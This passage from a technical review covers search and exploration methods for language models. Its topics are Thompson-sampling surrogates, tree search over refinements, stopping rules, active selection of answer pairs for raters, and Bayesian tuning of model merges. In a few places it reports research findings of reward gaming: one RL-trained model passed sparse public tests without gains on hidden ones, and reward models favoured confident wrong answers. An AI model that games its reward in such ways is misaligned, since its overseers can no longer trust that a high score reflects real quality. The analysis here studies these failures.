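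The result only approximates Thompson sampling. For drafts A and C from the earlier example, whose predictions are 0.80 ± 0.05 and 0.60 ± 0.30, maximising V gives probabilities of about 62% and 38%. Exact Thompson sampling would give 74% and 26%, so the approximation explores more here.

ToSFiT starts by scoring 16 texts and fitting a Gaussian process to the scores. Because a fit to so few scores can be overconfident, Menet and colleagues multiply the fitted prior amplitude by four. In each round, the language model writes 16 new texts and the surrogate predicts their scores. One small training step then makes a text more likely if its predicted score is higher than the model's current probabilities imply, and less likely if it is lower. In the standard setting, the search actually scores only one of the 16 texts and then updates the surrogate. When it scores all 16, training adds about 19%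 to the time the model takes to write them.

The regret bound for the method has two parts. One is similar to the bound that Srinivas and colleagues proved for upper confidence bounds. The other adds up, over all rounds, how far the trained model falls short of the maximum of V. With only one training step per round, the model can fall well short, and the theorem does not guarantee that this part stays small. Menet and colleagues conclude that the search should start from a language model and prompt that already produce sensible texts, and should change the model slowly. Their experiments support this. When they left the number of qubits out of the prompt in a quantum circuit task, the results were much worse. On a text task, a high learning rate helped at first, but then the model lost knowledge from pre-training and progress stalled.

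ToSFiT has been tested on three tasks, each scored automatically. In the first, one of Alibaba's Qwen models answers the question "How do I reset my password?", and the score is the similarity between the embeddings of its answer and a hidden reference answer. In the second, a protein language model proposes amino acid sequences, and the score is a standard index that predicts stability from the sequence. In the third, a model writes code for a six-qubit quantum circuit, and a simulator calculates the energy of the state that the circuit prepares, with lower energy scoring higher.

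Across 25 random seeds, ToSFiT found better texts than seven baselines given the same number of scores. The baselines were unguided generation, the fixed pool of 1,000, two reinforcement-learning methods, two evolutionary searches, and FIBO, which shows a language model the earlier candidates with their scores and prompts it to do Thompson sampling without a separate calculation.

The tasks suit the surrogate unusually well, though. For the password question, the surrogate's features for each answer are the first 256 numbers from the same embedding model that computes the score. Similarity to a fixed reference is a weighted sum of the numbers in an answer's normalised embedding, which is the kind of function this surrogate can learn. In a later version of the circuit task, the score is exactly a weighted sum of the surrogate's features. A learned reward model's score for an essay is unlikely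 to be such a simple function of any short description of the essay, so it would be harder for ToSFiT's surrogate to learn.

### Using several versions of the model as the posterior

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, drop the separate surrogate and read the uncertainty from the language models themselves. Suppose developers tune a model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible tuned model is

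π(c) = π_ref(c) · exp(r(c)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(c) = β · log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) + a constant.

A tuned model therefore contains an estimate of the reward function. With β = 0.1, if tuning makes one text ten times as likely and leaves the probability of another unchanged, the estimated reward of the first is about 0.23 higher. If developers tune several versions on different data, each contains its own estimate, and the spread between the estimates measures uncertainty about the reward.

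POETS usually keeps 16 versions. Each new score gets a separate random whole-number weight for each version, with an average of one. For any one version, about 37% of the scored texts have a weight of zero, another 37% have a weight of one and the rest have a higher weight. To write a new text, the search picks a version at random and generates the text with it. This imitates Thompson sampling, since the chosen version acts as one draw from the posterior. Because of the KL term, the version still generates a range of texts instead of always producing the one it rates highest.

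Sixteen separate language models would require far too many computing resources, so the versions share nearly all of their weights and differ only in small additions to the last layer. In one test with an eight-billion-parameter model, using 16 versions took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than using one.

Menet and colleagues' theory covers only exact Thompson sampling with a KL term, and they say their bound is not a guarantee for POETS, which only approximates that method. To check the uncertainty estimates, they compared the spread between versions with the squared errors in the implied rewards on three molecule-design tasks. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.50, and a perfectly calibrated model could reach at most 0.577. The versions disagree more where their errors are larger, but the correlation would be the same if every estimated variance were ten times too small. This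 result therefore can't rule out the overconfidence that makes a search stop exploring.

The paper also gives exact figures for a seven-qubit version of the circuit task. The table shows the average best score after a given number of evaluations. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that makes a text more likely when it scores above the average of its group. In LLM evolution, a language model combines and alters two earlier circuits. The last two methods change a circuit's gates at random, without a language model. In this experiment, POETS also reuses scores from recent rounds in training.

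| Method | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM evolution | 10.86 | 11.00 | 11.07 | 11.37 |
| ToSFiT | 10.34 | 10.81 | 11.04 | 11.58 |
| POETS | 10.31 | 10.77 | 11.15 | 11.52 |
| GRPO | 10.11 | 10.11 | 10.16 | 10.31 |
| Genetic algorithm | 9.56 | 10.32 | 11.12 | 12.92 |
| Evolution strategy | 9.57 | 10.65 | 11.54 | 12.93 |

The language models' prior knowledge helps for the first thousand evaluations or so. By 8,000 evaluations, random changes to the gates do much better, and generating them takes almost no time. This approach requires changes that always produce a valid circuit, and equivalent changes are much harder to design for an essay. Still, the result shows that when candidates are easy to score, a method that uses each score more cleverly can do worse than one that tries more candidates.

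On proteins, the language models did better. After 500 evaluations, POETS with a small protein model reached an average of 70.4. An evolutionary search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model with about 400 times as many parameters, reached 7.5, and the evolution strategy without a language model reached 7.6. After 4,000 evaluations, POETS reached 92.1, the DeepSeek search 95.8 and the evolution strategy 72.3. Given the standard errors, the difference between POETS and the DeepSeek search is too small to tell which did better. These scores are values of the stability index, and the experiments didn't measure the stability of any real protein.

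One experiment comes closer to the case of an imperfect reward model. Menet and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 175 programming problems, using the share of public tests passed as the reward. The problems had an average of only 2.65 public tests each, compared with 37.35 hidden tests for evaluation. GRPO learned to pass public tests without a matching gain on the hidden ones, while POETS's gains carried over to the hidden tests. However, to match the design of POETS, the researchers had given GRPO an extra part that learned faster than the rest of the network, so the comparison may exaggerate how badly ordinary GRPO overfits.

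The reason POETS did better here might not apply to a learned reward model. With few tests, a program can pass by luck, and versions trained on different samples will disagree about whether it is good. But if a reward model overrates confident answers, every version is trained on the same inflated scores and learns the same preference, so disagreement between versions won't reveal the error.

### Writing a new answer or refining an old one

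When a program fails a test, a language model can read the error message and try to fix the program. The search has to decide whether to ask for a new program or a repair, and which program to repair. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses Thompson sampling to make this choice. Because the language model produces the text, the search only has to choose between a few actions, so it can draw a value for each and compare them.

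The AB-MCTS method stores answers in a tree. The root is the problem, its children are first attempts, and each attempt's children are refinements of it. Each answer has a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree by repeatedly expanding its most promising parts. When people use it with language models, they give each node a fixed number of children, but any such number is arbitrary because the same prompt can always produce another answer.

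AB-MCTS gives every node an extra child, the GEN node, which represents generating a new answer at that point and has no text or score. At each node, the search chooses between the GEN node and the existing child answers. If it chooses the GEN node, the language model writes a new answer, which joins the tree as an ordinary child. If it chooses an existing answer, it moves down to that answer and makes the same choice again. Always choosing the GEN node at the root would be best-of-N, while choosing it only at nodes without child answers would repeatedly refine a single answer.

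It is hard to predict the score of an answer that doesn't exist yet. One version of AB-MCTS treats each existing answer and its refinements as a group. It assumes that individual scores vary around their group's average, and that these averages vary around an overall mean. A new answer starts a new group, so the method predicts its score from the scores of earlier groups. This prediction is usually less certain than those for existing groups, which encourages exploration.

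The other version keeps two distributions at each node, one for new answers and one for refinements of existing ones. Both are Beta distributions, which are standard for numbers between 0 and 1, and each starts with its two parameters at 0.5. A score r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second.

Suppose three first attempts at a program score 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The distribution for new answers then has parameters 1.5 and 2.5 and a mean of 0.375. The distribution for refinements has no data yet, so it is very wide, with a mean of 0.5. The search draws a number from each distribution and takes the action with the higher number, which is a refinement about 59% of the time. If two refinements then score 0.9 and 1.0, the mean for refinements rises to 0.8, and the search chooses to refine about 91% of the time. When it refines, it makes another Thompson draw to choose which answer to refine.

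The grouped version includes noise when it draws a possible score. The search is for a single excellent answer, so a branch with a mediocre average can be worth revisiting if its results vary a lot. Including the noise would waste tries if the goal were a high average.

Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on competitive programming problems with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and allowed up to 128 and 512 model calls per problem. They compared it with best-of-N and a tree search with five children per expansion. With GPT-4o, all versions of AB-MCTS beat both baselines at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better after that.

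They also compared it with best-of-N on three machine-learning competitions, using DeepSeek-V3. The version that keeps separate distributions for new answers and refinements, here using normal instead of Beta distributions, outperformed best-of-N on all three. The grouped version did slightly worse than best-of-N on one. Three competitions are too few to tell how often this would happen elsewhere.

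In the programming tests, the search used only the public tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. In the competitions, the search used a validation set split off from the training data. Neither score is exact. A program that passes every public test gets the highest possible score, even if it would fail a hidden one. But running a program provides evidence from outside the language model, and an error message often shows what to fix. A learned reward model's score for an essay has neither advantage. Misaki and colleagues suggest that a reward model could score answers to maths problems, but they didn't test this, and they list the need for a reliable scorer among the method's limitations.

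### Deciding when to stop

AB-MCTS runs until it has used its budget of model calls. Soft Reasoning stops when its score changes by less than 0.01 between rounds or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. For plain best-of-N, optimal stopping theory gives a more principled rule, which is easiest to state in ranks instead of scores, as in Jacobson and colleagues' work on adaptive best-of-N.

Suppose that the system writes drafts one at a time and that each draft costs c, measured in units of rank. If the best draft so far has rank u, the earlier formula gives an expected gain of (1 − u)²/2 from one more draft. The system should continue while this exceeds c, which means stopping as soon as the best rank reaches

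u* = 1 − √(2c).

Looking one draft ahead is enough here because the expected gain from each new draft never rises as the search goes on, so if another draft isn't worth generating now, none will be later.

With c = 0.005, the system stops at the first draft with a rank of at least 0.9. This takes ten drafts on average, and the winner's average rank is 0.95, which leaves 0.90 after subtracting c for each draft. With the same c, the best fixed number of drafts is 13, which gives an average rank of about 0.93 and a net result of about 0.86. The adaptive rule gets a better draft from fewer attempts on average because it continues only until a draft is good enough.

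Writing drafts one at a time can keep the user waiting, since about 12% of searches would need more than 20 drafts. A system can instead write them in batches and add a penalty for the wait to the penalty for the drafts. For a batch of four, the drafts carry a penalty of 0.02, and the wait might add another 0.03. At u = 0.8, the gain of 0.066 calculated earlier exceeds the total penalty of 0.05, so the system should write another batch. At u = 0.85, the gain would be only about 0.039, so it should stop. If the server is busy or the user is impatient, the penalty for waiting is higher and the system should stop at a lower rank.

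The system can't turn scores into ranks without knowing how scores are distributed for the prompt. Suppose four drafts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 3.0. The last draft looks exceptional if scores follow a bell curve, but it is an ordinary success if the reward model gives about 3.0 to every correct answer and the problem is moderately hard. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the best of four drafts has an average rank of 0.8 whatever the scores are, so the system can't distinguish a lucky search from an unlucky one. It needs a surrogate for the distribution of scores, based on past prompts or an assumed shape. If the surrogate overestimates how many high scores the prompt can produce, the system will generate extra drafts that add almost nothing.

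If the score is an exact check of the answer, the system can stop at the first answer that passes. When five in eight answers are correct, as in the arithmetic example, this takes 1.6 drafts on average. With a learned reward model, the system stops at the first draft whose score is high enough, whether the draft is good or overrated. Suppose 10% of drafts reach the threshold, 6% because they are good and 4% because the reward model overrates them. The search then returns an overrated draft 40% of the time, even if its estimates of rank are perfect.

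## How are outputs chosen for human raters to compare?

When human choices are used to correct the reward model during the search, the search algorithm must select which two outputs to show the next rater. Developers usually have the language model write two answers to each prompt and send both for comparison, which *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. Many of these comparisons add little information, because the reward model could already have predicted the choice or because the answers are so alike that the choice is almost random.

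Active methods generate more than two answers to each prompt and use the reward model's uncertainty to select two for comparison. The reward model is the surrogate, and it changes with each batch of raters' choices.

### Uncertainty from an ensemble of small heads

An ordinary reward model returns a single score for an answer, with no measure of uncertainty. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, an index z, and returns a score r̂(x, y | z). Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, and the spread of the scores across z measures epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary Thompson sampling requires drawing a reward function from the posterior, which the system does by picking z at random.

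The simplest version is an ensemble. A language model converts the prompt and answer into an embedding, and several small networks, called heads, each turn that embedding into a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues put ten heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and left the model's weights unchanged. The language model uses most of the compute but runs only once per answer, so ten scores take little more compute than one.

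The heads start from different random weights and train on the same choices. To stop them from becoming too similar, the training loss includes a penalty:

loss = average over z of Σ −log σ(r̂(x, chosen | z) − r̂(x, rejected | z)) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The sum runs over the recorded choices, θ stands for the current weights of the heads, and θ₀ for their random starting weights. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps each head's weights near their starting values unless fitting the choices moves them away. The heads therefore learn to give similar scores to answers like those that raters have compared, and their scores for other answers remain as varied as at the start. Performance improved with more heads up to about ten, then levelled off.

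If two answers have nearly the same embeddings, the ensemble will show no uncertainty about which is better. BOPRO had similar trouble with near-identical programs.

Disagreement between heads is different from noise in the raters' choices. Take two pairs of answers for which the average prediction is a 50% chance that the rater prefers the first. For one pair, every head predicts 50%. For the other, half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%. A single reward model could give 50% for both. With an ensemble, the variance of the rater's choice splits into two parts:

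p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across heads,

where p is one head's prediction and p̄ is the average. For the first pair this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so the choice is pure noise and would teach the reward model nothing. For the second it is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and the choice would show which heads are closer to the truth about raters.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether their ensemble's uncertainty was informative. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly. Earlier work on epistemic neural networks had linked such joint predictions to better decisions.

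### Infomax and double Thompson sampling

The table shows made-up scores from four heads for four drafts that answer the same prompt.

| Draft | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| F | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| G | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| H | −0.9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Infomax sends the rater the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble. For every pair, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each head's two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first draft, then computes the variance of these probabilities across the heads. For G and H, the four probabilities are 0.87, 0.13, 0.86 and 0.14, with a variance of 0.18. For E and F, they are 0.60, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.40, with a variance of 0.02. No other pair has a variance above 0.03, so infomax picks G and H, although every head ranks both below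 E and F.

Double Thompson sampling looks for two drafts that each have some chance of being the best. It picks a head at random and takes the draft that head scores highest. It then keeps picking heads at random until one scores a different draft highest, and takes that as the second draft. If 30 tries don't produce a different draft, it picks another one at random. Heads 1 and 3 score E highest and heads 2 and 4 score F highest, so the rater always compares E with F.

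Comparing G with H can help to predict raters' choices between other drafts, though it would be a waste if the only goal were to find the best of these four. The heads that score G above H also score E above F. Perhaps E and G are brief, F and H are long, and the heads differ in how they score brevity. A choice between G and H would then be strong evidence of whether raters like brevity, which would help with E and F and with many other prompts. A choice between E and F would be weaker evidence, because every head predicts a fairly close contest.

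### The first test on language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues say their results are the first to show substantial benefits from active exploration in tuning large language models. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help, and Gemini Nano generated 100 answers to each. An exploration rule selected two of the answers, and a simulated rater chose between them. After every 32 choices, the researchers trained the reward model on the most recent ones.

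The researchers measured progress with best-of-N, using N = 100. For each of 2,048 new prompts, they took the draft that the learned reward model scored highest out of 100, and the simulated rater gave the probability of preferring it to a single ordinary draft from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The language model never changed, so a higher win rate could only come from a better reward model.

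Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate, and it needed only roughly 3,000 comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration, which favours answers with high predicted scores but uses a single reward model without uncertainty, was the best of the rules tested without an ensemble. It still did much worse than double Thompson sampling, so the gain came from the uncertainty estimates and not just from showing raters better answers.

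Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax selects pairs for the information they provide, whether or not it helps to find good answers. This fits the way they measured success. At first, the heads' predictions differ on broad questions, such as whether raters like long answers, and almost any informative pair helps settle them. Later, settling a difference over two poor answers may not change which of 100 drafts ranks first.

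One prompt from the evaluation set shows how an early mistake can persist. The simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. With double Thompson sampling, the reward model's prediction dropped below 50% at times, but its uncertainty range always included values above 50%, and later comparisons on other prompts corrected the prediction. With Boltzmann exploration, the reward model ended up favouring the wrong answer. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

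Dwaracherla and colleagues also speculate that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of comparisons, based on the curvature of a plot that they call inconclusive. All the win rates in their experiment appeared to level off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. That would also limit the gains from choosing better pairs.

### Learning from users and learning from paid raters

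Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, argue that pairs of answers should be chosen differently for users and for paid raters. When ChatGPT asks a user which of two answers is better, both should be good, because the user wanted help. A paid rater costs the same however poor the answers are, and only the final model matters.

For a system that learns while serving users, they measure the regret of each comparison as

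r*(x, best answer) − [r*(x, y₁) + r*(x, y₂)]/2.

If the true rewards in the earlier example are the averages across the four heads, showing a user E and F loses almost no reward, while showing G and H loses 2 points. When learning happens before deployment, the quality of the answers shown doesn't matter, and the aim is to train the best possible model with the fewest comparisons.

Their method, SEA, selects the first answer by Thompson sampling. When it is learning from users, it selects the second answer the same way (double Thompson sampling). When it is learning from paid raters, it selects the answer whose comparison with the first is most uncertain across the heads. In the example, this would pair E with H, or F with G. One draft in each of these pairs might be the best, but the other can be one that no head scores highest.

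SEA also updates the language model as choices arrive, so the candidates improve during the search. The main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SEA also keeps a reward model with 20 heads to select the pairs. After the first thousand comparisons, about 30% of the language model's training signal comes from labels produced by randomly picked heads, which use none of the budget for raters.

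Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with one to seven billion parameters, 20 candidates per post and at most 50,000 comparisons. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as a passive method to reach the same win rate. The passive method also updated its language model continually, so this reduction was in addition to any benefit from fresh answers.

They then compared three ways of choosing pairs with the smallest language model: double Thompson sampling, the SEA rule for paid raters, and a rule similar to infomax that picks the pair with the most uncertain difference in scores. Double Thompson sampling showed raters the best answers during learning, and the infomax-like rule showed the worst. But when the researchers tested the trained language models on new posts, the SEA rule for paid raters did best, the infomax-like rule came second and double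 Thompson sampling came last.

Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling keeps selecting two answers of similar high quality. Comparing such similar answers reveals less about the raters and gives DPO a weaker training signal. Liu and colleagues also tested the 2024 Google design, which uses a fixed language model and best-of-N, and found that it stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Its candidates never got better, which limited how much choosing well among them could help.

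### From 200,000 choices to 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combines infomax with a continually updated language model. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2024 Google experiment. Their system starts from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, and its prompts cover a much wider range than that experiment's, including coding, maths, science and writing. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, infomax picks two, and a simulated rater chooses between them. After every 64 choices, the system updates the reward model and then the language model.

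The reward model has 100 ensemble members, built differently from the 2024 heads. Each member's score is the sum of a shared estimate and the outputs of two small networks, one random and fixed, the other trained on raters' choices. The trained network can cancel the random network's output where raters' choices contradict it. For answers unlike any that raters have compared, the random output remains, so the members disagree. These additions increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

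One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Infomax selects the answers "positive" and "Neutral.", while the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between the two answers in the second pair would show at most a preference about wording.

The system needed fewer than 20,000 rater choices to match conventional training on 200,000. In conventional, or offline, training, the original language model writes all the answers and raters compare them before the reward model and language model learn from the choices. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that updated both models continually but had raters compare random pairs. It did much better than offline training, and infomax added a further gain, so infomax accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

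Earlier online systems improved for a while under continual updating and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that makes each answer more or less likely. Without it, they would have had to stop training earlier or make the model learn more slowly, and both gave worse results.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit each method's win rate after n choices with

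w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for that method. The share of comparisons that the trained model loses, 1 − w, then falls by a constant factor each time the number of choices doubles. If b is larger for one method, its advantage keeps growing. For a gain of about ten at 20,000 choices to reach 1,000 at a million, b has to be about twice as large for the new method as for offline training.

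By this projection, the new method would do as well with a million choices as offline training would with a billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so both numbers are far beyond the range of the data. If the new method's curve flattened slightly, most of the projected gain could disappear, and the win rates in the 2024 experiment did level off.

### Why use a rule that lost in 2024?

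Asghari and colleagues show that infomax works well in a different system. They don't compare it with double Thompson sampling, so their results don't show that the 2024 ranking was wrong.

Continual updating may remove infomax's main weakness, though neither Google paper tests this. In the 2024 paper, an unchanging model wrote 100 answers to each prompt. Many were probably poor, so the most uncertain pair could easily be two answers that nobody would want. In the 2026 paper, the language model had already learned from earlier choices to favour better answers, so the most uncertain pair was more likely to matter. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, because uncertainty-based selection beat double Thompson sampling once the language model was learning too. But the result also fits their own explanation, that DPO learns more from pairs that differ in quality.

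The reward model was used differently in 2024 too, when it only had to identify the best of 100 answers. In the 2026 system, the language model also learns from pairs of answers, one with the highest predicted score and one with the lowest. Errors in the predicted scores of poor answers now affect training, so comparing two poor answers is less wasteful than before.

The size of the ensemble may matter too. Ten heads give only a rough estimate of each pair's variance, with a typical error of about 47% of the true variance if predictions are normally distributed. With 100 answers there are 4,950 pairs, and picking the largest estimate tends to select a pair whose variance looks large by chance. With 16 answers and 100 ensemble members, there are only 120 pairs and the typical error is about 14%. An experiment that changed these features one at a time could show which made the difference.

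*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared infomax directly with double Thompson sampling and other rules, using answers from 30 language models. Two new rules beat both infomax and double Thompson sampling. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws one reward function and picks the answer it scores highest, then draws another and picks the answer it scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, using an optimistic estimate for one answer and a pessimistic one for the other. In the earlier example, double reversed Thompson sampling would compare E or F with G or H.

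Both rules build on earlier evidence that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either of them is. Melikidze and colleagues used these rules to build datasets that matched or beat those built by fixed recipes, with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Their system needs a judgement on one pair of answers per prompt, while one of the fixed recipes needs judgements of four answers.

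Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in reward isn't always better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method called active preference learning, which first selects the prompts for which the language model's answers are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the rewards implied by the language model's own probabilities. The method gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about twenty times as long per update. Liu and colleagues had found that the same method helped with a one-billion-parameter model but hardly at all with a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

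This result is not direct evidence against infomax or double Thompson sampling, because the method has no ensemble. Unpredictable answers can mean that there are many good ways to respond. The candidates also came from a single language model, so they probably differed less than candidates from 30 models of very different sizes would. However, random selection sometimes ruined a small Gemma model's general abilities when the model was trained to be harmless, while active preference learning largely avoided this.

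### Optimism about the wrong comparison

Other methods explore through optimism. They fit a reward function that explains the choices so far and makes the best achievable result look as good as possible, rather than measuring disagreement between heads. The language model then moves towards answers that might be excellent. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this can waste comparisons for a very long time.

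A rater's choice between two answers gives information only about the difference between their rewards. A method called VPO measures its optimism relative to a fixed baseline, so it favours answers whose advantage over the baseline is uncertain. But it draws both answers for the rater from the current language model. If two answers both have an uncertain advantage over the baseline, VPO may keep comparing them with each other, which provides no information about how either compares with the baseline.

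Li and Yan give an example with one good answer, which has a true reward of 1, and two bad answers, which have a true reward of 0. The reference model gives all three the same probability, and the baseline mostly or always uses the good answer. With probability 4/9, the first comparison includes only bad answers. The optimistic fit then gives the good answer the lowest possible reward and at least one bad answer the highest, because nothing in the data contradicts this. The language model almost stops producing the good answer, which is then very unlikely to appear in a later comparison.

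How long this lasts depends on r_max, the highest reward that the method considers possible, and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. With probability at least 16%, VPO falls short of the best achievable result by at least half a point in every round from the second until round

exp(r_max/β)/2.

With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, close to the value that worked best for InstructGPT, it is more than 10²¹.

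One fix is to compare an answer from the current model with one from the reference model, which is how Li and Yan interpret two related methods, XPO and SELM. This can fail if the reference model usually writes bad answers, because almost any decent answer beats a bad one, so raters' choices don't show which of two decent answers is better. The proven loss in this example is much smaller, at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64, so the example is a weaker objection.

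One proposal compares an answer from the latest model with one from the previous version, and measures optimism relative to the latest version, so the baseline improves as the language model does. Its regret bound after T rounds grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 when β = 0.1. Earlier guarantees had a slightly better dependence on T but included factors that grow exponentially with r_max/β, which this bound avoids.

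These theorems cover a small set of possible answers with no prompts, and Li and Yan ran no experiments with language models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, XPO did slightly better than passive exploration with the smallest model and worse with the larger ones, though this could have other causes. Infomax avoids the mismatch in the VPO example because it measures uncertainty about the same comparison it sends to the rater.

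### The limits of simulated raters

No person chose between answers in any of these experiments. In both Google studies, the simulated rater is a larger reward model trained on real human choices. It scores two answers, converts the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and uses that probability to draw a choice at random. The same simulator is both the only source of feedback and the gold reward for evaluating the final system.

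The win rate therefore measures how well the system has learned the simulator's preferences, but not how far those preferences differ from real people's. If the simulator scores confident wrong answers above hedged correct ones, as the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues tended to, a more efficient search will learn that preference from fewer choices, and this will register as an improvement in the evaluation.

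The 2024 simulator agreed with held-out human choices about 75% of the time. Some of the remaining 25% reflects disagreement between people rather than simulator error, but the win rate can't separate the two. Given the same pair twice, the simulator makes the same choice only about 62% of the time on average, which is what a preference of roughly three to one would produce. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this as a pool of raters with different tastes, so the system learns the preferences of the pool and not of any one person.

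Both studies used a simulator much larger than the model being trained, because human preferences may be more complex than anything a small reward model can represent. But the simulator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the learning system assumes the same formula. Real raters often depart from it, and they can also get tired or skim long answers. These experiments therefore can't show how well infomax works with real raters.

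Changing the rater can change how methods rank. When Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of a reward model, SEA still came first, but the results for two rival methods reversed. XPO now finished ahead of passive exploration, while active preference learning started well and then fell behind it.

Oh and colleagues used an old, weak reward model as the judge and also tested the trained models on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Win rates often exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%, a failure that win rates alone would not have shown. Stronger judges gave less extreme results, but choosing pairs actively didn't reliably prevent the drop in accuracy. Melikidze and colleagues also used a language model in place of human raters, but their results depend less on its preferences because they evaluated their trained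 models on outside benchmarks, including maths problems with known answers.

A simulator also returns choices immediately. The system that Asghari and colleagues built updates after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take about 312 rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before. If human raters needed an hour per round, collecting the choices would take 13 days around the clock. Offline training can send out all 200,000 comparisons at once. Larger batches would reduce the waiting in Asghari and colleagues' system, but it would then choose more of its pairs using out-of-date estimates of its uncertainty.

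## How are whole model variants chosen?

Developers also choose between whole versions of a language model. The candidates may be checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), mixtures of several models' weights, or one model under different system prompts (instructions the model receives before every conversation). Each version will answer many prompts, so developers run all of them on the same set of prompts and compare their average scores.

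Bayesian optimisation is better suited to choosing a model variant than to choosing a single answer. A few numbers can describe a mixture of models, while an embedding of a text has hundreds or thousands. Scoring each variant also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer the whole set of prompts.

### Tuning a merge

Suppose developers have trained two copies of a base model, one to follow instructions and one to solve maths problems. If θ_base, θ₁ and θ₂ are the three sets of weights, a merged model has the weights

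θ(λ) = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base).

Each difference in brackets is what training added to the base model, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each addition to keep. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives the first model. If they add up to 1, the base weights cancel out and the merge is a weighted average, λ₁θ₁ + (1 − λ₁)θ₂. Merging requires no further training, but the models must have the same architecture so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others.

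To tune the merge, the search picks values for λ, computes the merged weights, runs the merged model on the evaluation prompts and averages the scores. It then refits the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, and the acquisition rule picks the next λ.

In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) took about four minutes to build and test a simple merge of two four-billion-parameter models. At that speed, testing every combination of ten values for each of four settings would take 28 days on one GPU, while a search with 100 trials would take less than seven hours.

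### An early case with one setting

In *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) merged pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from two seven-billion-parameter models, Baichuan2 and DeepSeek. They tuned a single merging weight to maximise the merged model's score on labelled questions held out for this purpose.

The merged checkpoints had to come from nearby points in training. When the researchers merged a Baichuan2 checkpoint from early in training with one from near the end, accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark fell to 25%, about the same as guessing.

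For the four pairs of neighbouring checkpoints with full results, the tuned merge's average over four benchmarks was 0.5 to 1.9 points above that of the better checkpoint. It was only 0.4 to 0.6 points above the best of the other merging methods, which included plain averaging. The search helped little in some cases because many weights worked. For one pair of late checkpoints, 76 of 100 randomly chosen weights produced a merge that beat both checkpoints.

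The small lead over other methods may also be partly chance. When Liu and colleagues tuned the weight on different fractions of the held-out questions, accuracy on the exam benchmark varied between 55.8% and 56.6% with no clear trend. But on three other benchmarks, a weight tuned on the exam benchmark performed about as well as weights tuned on those benchmarks, or better.

### Several goals at once

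A merge that is better at maths may be worse at following instructions. To search for the variant with the highest combined score, someone must first decide how many points on maths are worth one point on instruction following. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation leaves that decision until the end. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of variants for which no other variant is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

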